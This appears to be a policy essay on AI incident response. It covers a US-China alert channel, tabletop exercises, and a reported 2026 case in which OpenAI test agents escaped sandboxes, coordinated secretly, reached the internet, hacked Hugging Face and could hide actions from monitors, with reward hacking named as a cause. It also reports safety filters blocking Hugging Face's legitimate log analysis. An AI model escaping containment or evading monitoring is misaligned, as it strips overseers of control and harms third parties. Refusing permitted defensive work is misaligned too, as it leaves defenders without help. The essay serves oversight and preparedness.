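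Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that in November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November.

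Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement contains this. A duty officer cannot follow an agreement that isn't written down. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

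The hardest open question is when one side should call the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings but many more of them, and each would reveal that an American or Chinese company had lost control of its product. Chan's would be easier to agree on, but the call would come only after the harm had occurred.

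*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a LessWrong post, argues for escalating while countries can still contain the incident together, and tests a sequence of eight criteria against real cases. The two governments could combine the proposals by having technical staff exchange routine notices about break-ins and reserving the leaders' line for serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that touches nuclear command systems.

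Triolo thinks both governments first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. The United States has such rules only in some states. Next, the two governments need an agreed threshold and technical staff for the channel. They also have to believe each other's warnings. An American official who calls Beijing to say that an AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese power company may sound like someone covering up a deliberate attack. It would help if both sides had agreed in advance to share evidence such as the agent's logs. Triolo doubts that the channel can last unless it protects that kind of sensitive information.

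Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Those relations might still allow for a phone number, a list of staff and one page of thresholds.

### Harm that is fast or irreversible

Response plans are least useful against the accidents that people fear most. A list of emergency contacts will not help much if a catastrophe takes only minutes or cannot be reversed. Zhang and colleagues compare AI to fire and say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes.

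Any plan that depends on people risks being too slow. Suppose an agent's attack starts on one computer and the number of infected computers doubles every ten minutes. If it takes 90 minutes to reach the person who can stop it, 512 computers will be infected. An automatic cut-off that works within five minutes would stop it at one or two. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically in a crash, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down, for the same reason. These cut-offs also stop harmless activity by mistake, so they suit systems that people can restart with little loss. They act in the third phase of the plan but have to be set up in the first.

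Irreversible harm is harder to plan for. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, no one can reliably get every copy back. A developer can still limit the damage by warning the likely targets and helping them strengthen their defences. If an engineered virus were released, health authorities would be responsible for most of the useful planning.

Defenders of response plans reply that most foreseeable incidents are slower and easier to repair. When Chinese companies and local governments rushed to use the AI agent OpenClaw in early 2026, the national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. A company with backups and an off switch could recover from such a loss in a day. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life and argues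 that resilience should be central to national AI strategy.

The reply is right about the number of incidents, but the rare ones may still account for most of the harm. Suppose a country expects 100 ordinary AI incidents a year that cost $1 million each, and faces a 1% annual chance of an irreversible accident costing $100 billion. A response plan that halves the ordinary damage saves $50 million a year, which easily justifies spending a few million dollars on staff and exercises. The expected loss from the big accident is $1 billion a year, and the plan hardly changes it. A developer should therefore write the plan, but a reviewer shouldn't accept it in place of a safeguard against irreversible harm.

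## Testing the plan against exercises and the incidents of 2026

A response plan that looks complete can still fail on the first night because the duty manager doesn't answer the phone or decides that the alarm is nothing unusual. A tabletop exercise, in which the people responsible for carrying out the plan talk through an invented incident, is a cheap way to find such problems. OpenAI and Anthropic found them through real incidents in 2026.

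### Running a tabletop exercise

The organiser first picks a decision to test, such as who may stop an agent on a Sunday, and writes a scenario that forces somebody to make it. The players don't see the scenario beforehand. They play their own roles, and if the head of security would be asleep at that hour, a deputy plays instead. Other people play a customer, a regulator, a journalist and the company whose computers the agent has broken into. One person only keeps the record.

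The organiser hands out new information at set times, whether or not the players have finished with the last piece. The early messages should be ambiguous. After each message, the recorder writes down every decision, including a decision to wait, along with who made it, when, and what that person knew.

This invented exercise is for the developer of the coding agent and takes two hours to play.

| Time in the scenario | New information | Decision to record |
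|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 10:00 | A monitoring tool reports odd activity during a hacking test | Does the test stop, and who else hears about it? |
| Saturday, 16:00 | An engineer remembers seeing an agent reach the internet a month ago | Does this change the first decision? |
| Sunday, 05:00 | A shared server crashes, and staff find an administrator account that nobody on the staff created | What must be true before testing restarts? |
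| Sunday, 12:00 | Another company announces a break-in | Who checks whether our agent did it? |
| Sunday, 15:00 | A journalist calls | Who answers, and with what? |
| Monday, 09:00 | The chief executive wants to resume work | Who may approve this? |

The first four messages resemble what OpenAI's staff learned over about seven weeks in the summer of 2026.

The players go over the record the same day, while they still remember why they made each decision. Every failure then belongs in the risk register, with an owner, a deadline and often a budget. A few weeks later, the organiser replays the part that went wrong. If an exercise leads to no changes, the scenario was probably too easy.

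A discussion exercise doesn't show whether people can be reached, because everyone is already in the room. Suppose the plan needs four people, and each answers the phone within 15 minutes on 90% of weekends. If their absences are independent, all four will answer on only about 66% of weekends. If each also has an equally reachable deputy, all four roles will be covered on about 96%. An unannounced call on a Sunday morning is a better test of this.

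Players can also announce that they have cut off the agent's network access when nobody has checked that they could. Somebody has to try it on a test system and time it. A RAND study by Somani and colleagues recommended that developers practise their escalation procedures, and the same applies to containment.

OpenAI ran an exercise of this kind in September, after two months of repairs to its research systems. It set teams of AI agents to break out of their isolated environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do so with more effort. OpenAI designed and judged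 the exercise itself, but the agents still found weaknesses that the summer's repairs had missed.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | Event or decision |
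|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of a shared server, and switch it off |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
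| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alarm, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
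| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

Detection worked on 27 June, when the alarm came two weeks before the attack and responders traced it to the right test. The mistake was letting the test continue. Suspicious activity can look like success in a hacking test, so staff need to know beforehand which behaviour falls outside the test. Agents that were supposed to work separately were exchanging messages, which could have been grounds for an automatic stop. OpenAI is now writing such triggers and specifying who may pause work, isolate a system or approve a restart.

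OpenAI's commercial products already had an automatic review system that could have helped. When OpenAI ran it on a sample of the agents' work after the attack, the system flagged many dangerous actions. OpenAI had left such safeguards off to measure what the models could do. But a monitor that only alerts a person doesn't lower a model's score, so a developer can turn off the filters for a test and leave the monitor on.

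OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the observation from late May did not reach the leaders who handled the outage in July. They repaired the server without understanding that agents were using it to work together. The repair accidentally erased the message board, and by 8 July agents had built another. One of the four mechanisms Xi asked for in 2019 was sharing risk information between departments, which OpenAI failed to do within its own company.

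The restart on 7 July was also too early. Responders had closed the route they knew about, but agents found another within about a day. Under the coding agent's invented plan, an outside tester would have had to approve the restart first. The tester might still have missed the new route, but would have had no deadline to meet for the hacking tests.

#### From the alarm to the shutdown

The alarm came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about five o'clock on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later, and in the meantime agents kept extending their access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Under that stricter rule,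 the tests would have stopped about five hours earlier.

The 27 June alarm came on a Saturday, the 5 July alarm came on a Sunday, and the attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Three cases are too few to show a pattern, but a plan that works only in office hours would have missed all of them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists faster alerts among the company's fixes, so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

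OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of research models behind the attack was shut down, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had missed. A developer needs an up-to-date list of which models are running and where, because nobody can compile one reliably during an emergency.

#### The victim's response

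Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days after it ended, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police. This also helped OpenAI. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. California says OpenAI learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. OpenAI gives more credit to its own alarm on 19 July, but Hugging Face had gone public three days earlier.

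Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, The Record reported. Few plans would have anticipated this problem. Any organisation that expects to use AI in an emergency should first test the models on old attack logs. If the filters block the test, it can arrange special access with the developer or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

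California alleges that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also got into four other services.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI left out almost everything its employees were thinking. Outsiders know that on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, but not what they knew or feared at the time. This is a serious gap because it makes it hard to judge which rule would have changed their minds.

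### The Medicare portal and the legal deadlines

Notification took far longer in Australia. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

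The 84 days cover both the time OpenAI took to notice and the time it took to tell the government. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July. If the review found the Medicare case in early September, detection was slow and notification was quick, but if staff knew in July, notification was slow. A prepared developer would record when it detected each incident and when it notified the government, and would keep a list of whom to call at each government.

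The table shows when a report would have been due if each deadline had applied, counting from the first sign of trouble.

| Start of the clock | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, around when a team saw the forbidden access | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June | Public disclosure on 21 July |
| 27 June, first alarm | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July | Public disclosure on 21 July |
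| 20 July, link to Hugging Face found | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August | Public disclosure on 21 July |
| 18 June, Medicare access | 21 June | 23 June | 3 July | Government told on 10 September |

OpenAI would have met any of these deadlines if they had been counted from 20 July, because it told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day. Most of the delay came earlier, when staff had signs of trouble but did not recognise them as an incident.

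Probably none of the deadlines legally applied. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. California's SB 53 was in force, but there are no reports that either break-in hurt anyone, so a lawyer seeking to apply its deadline would have to argue that the models' deception had made a catastrophe more likely. The EU's *Code of Practice* mainly concerns models that companies put on the market. The research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

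All three sets of rules also concern reports to the authorities, so a company could meet every deadline without telling the victim. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). At that scale, a developer needs a standard letter stating what the agent accessed or altered, when, and which passwords to change.

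### Anthropic's tests and OpenClaw

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, with some breaches as early as April. Anadolu Agency, which reported the announcement, attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests. Software that one of the models published ran on 15 outside systems. On 9 September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

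In this case, the failure came before the test began. Before each test, a developer can check from inside the test environment whether the outside world is reachable, and cancel the test if it is. This check takes minutes and would catch the simplest mistakes, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which found ways out that nobody knew existed.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. That is a fair point about the technology, but it doesn't excuse the decisions OpenAI made on 27 June and 7 July.

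Chinese authorities acted on less evidence when they restricted OpenClaw, an AI agent that the national computer emergency team had warned might delete data. Users had managed without OpenClaw until recently, so limiting it caused fairly little disruption, and officials could lift the limits later. The break-even probability was therefore low enough to justify acting on a warning of this kind. Restricting who may install a program is also much easier than containing a model that is trying to escape.

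### The pauses and the conditions for restarting

OpenAI stopped work several times between July and September. It also set the conditions for starting again.

| What OpenAI stopped | What it wanted before restarting | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research work in which its leading models could run code or use tools with internet access | A safer way to run code, and a separate check of each piece of work | In stages; a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting in mid-August |
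| Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Stronger research environments, attacks on them by testers, and wider monitoring | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | Smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards | 28 August |
| Training and tool use of its most capable models, after the escape of 20 September | Containment tests, repairs and no internet access | 1 October |

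OpenAI traced part of the agents' behaviour to rewards for cheating during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* gave the date as 28 August. Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August.

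OpenAI and California agree that work was under way again on 1 October after the September pause. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It says the pause lasted 11 days, counting from the escape on 20 September, while California says it lasted five, counting from OpenAI's announcement on 25 September.

The conditions were sensible, and OpenAI's exercise with its own agents found flaws that it could repair before restarting. But no outsider had to agree that OpenAI had met the conditions. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The lack of verification was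 a problem because OpenAI relies on monitoring when containment fails.

OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The assessors get access to internal models, source code and staff. The terms ITPro describes don't include the power to stop a training run, so an assessor who finds a problem still has to persuade OpenAI to act on it.

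### Investigations since October

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

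California claims that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during tests and had made only 27 of these cases public. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's reports to the state. Many of the cases may have been minor, and they are not confirmed cyberattacks. California also complains that OpenAI answered its demand for documents with a 14-page letter about incidents already public.

The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not directly under SB 53. It wants each of OpenAI's two main entities to pay a fine of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by both entities, the fines would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though the state could count violations in other ways. It also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from unlawful conduct, and either remedy could affect the company far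 more.

No court has ruled on any of this. Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI, and cited the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including test tasks that may have been impossible and agents that influenced one another. An attack on Hugging Face in particular was hard to predict, but an escape of some kind was much easier to predict because agents had already reached the internet in May. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

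Five people told Reuters that staff had already raised security concerns with OpenAI's executives and board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). Reuters' sources also said that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security review of each change. OpenAI says it regularly checks these tools and keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems.

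Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed on 18 November that her office was investigating OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that may have broken into banks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026). Mayes has not decided whether to bring criminal charges. The Vietnamese site's report is weak evidence on its own.

### Precaution or reaction

OpenAI presents its August pause as a safety commitment "put into action", and there is a good case for this view. The stricter security requirements imposed significant costs and delays on its research. OpenAI also restricted work on Astra before it had proof that the model was dangerous. In September, it stopped its most advanced work after a single agent gained limited internet access, and it later shelved GPT-6.1.

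The case against is that OpenAI did not pause for long until its agents had attacked another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the summer look like a series of missed chances. OpenAI did not pause after the forbidden internet access in May or the alarm in June. The takeover of a server in July interrupted the tests for about two days, but only after it had caused an outage. Under Zhejiang's typhoon rule, officials would have acted in May or June and accepted that the precaution might prove unnecessary.

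The evidence fits the view that OpenAI reacted to one harm and then became more cautious. In June, it continued a test despite an alarm. By September, it was cautious enough to pause its most advanced training for 11 days after one escape. But both of its long pauses began after an agent had already escaped, so they don't show that OpenAI would stop for a warning alone.

If staff follow the 30-minute rule, they will sometimes stop work for alarms that turn out to be false, and OpenAI could publish how often this happens. A count of zero after several months would suggest that either the alarm is remarkably accurate or staff are still explaining alarms away, as they did in June.
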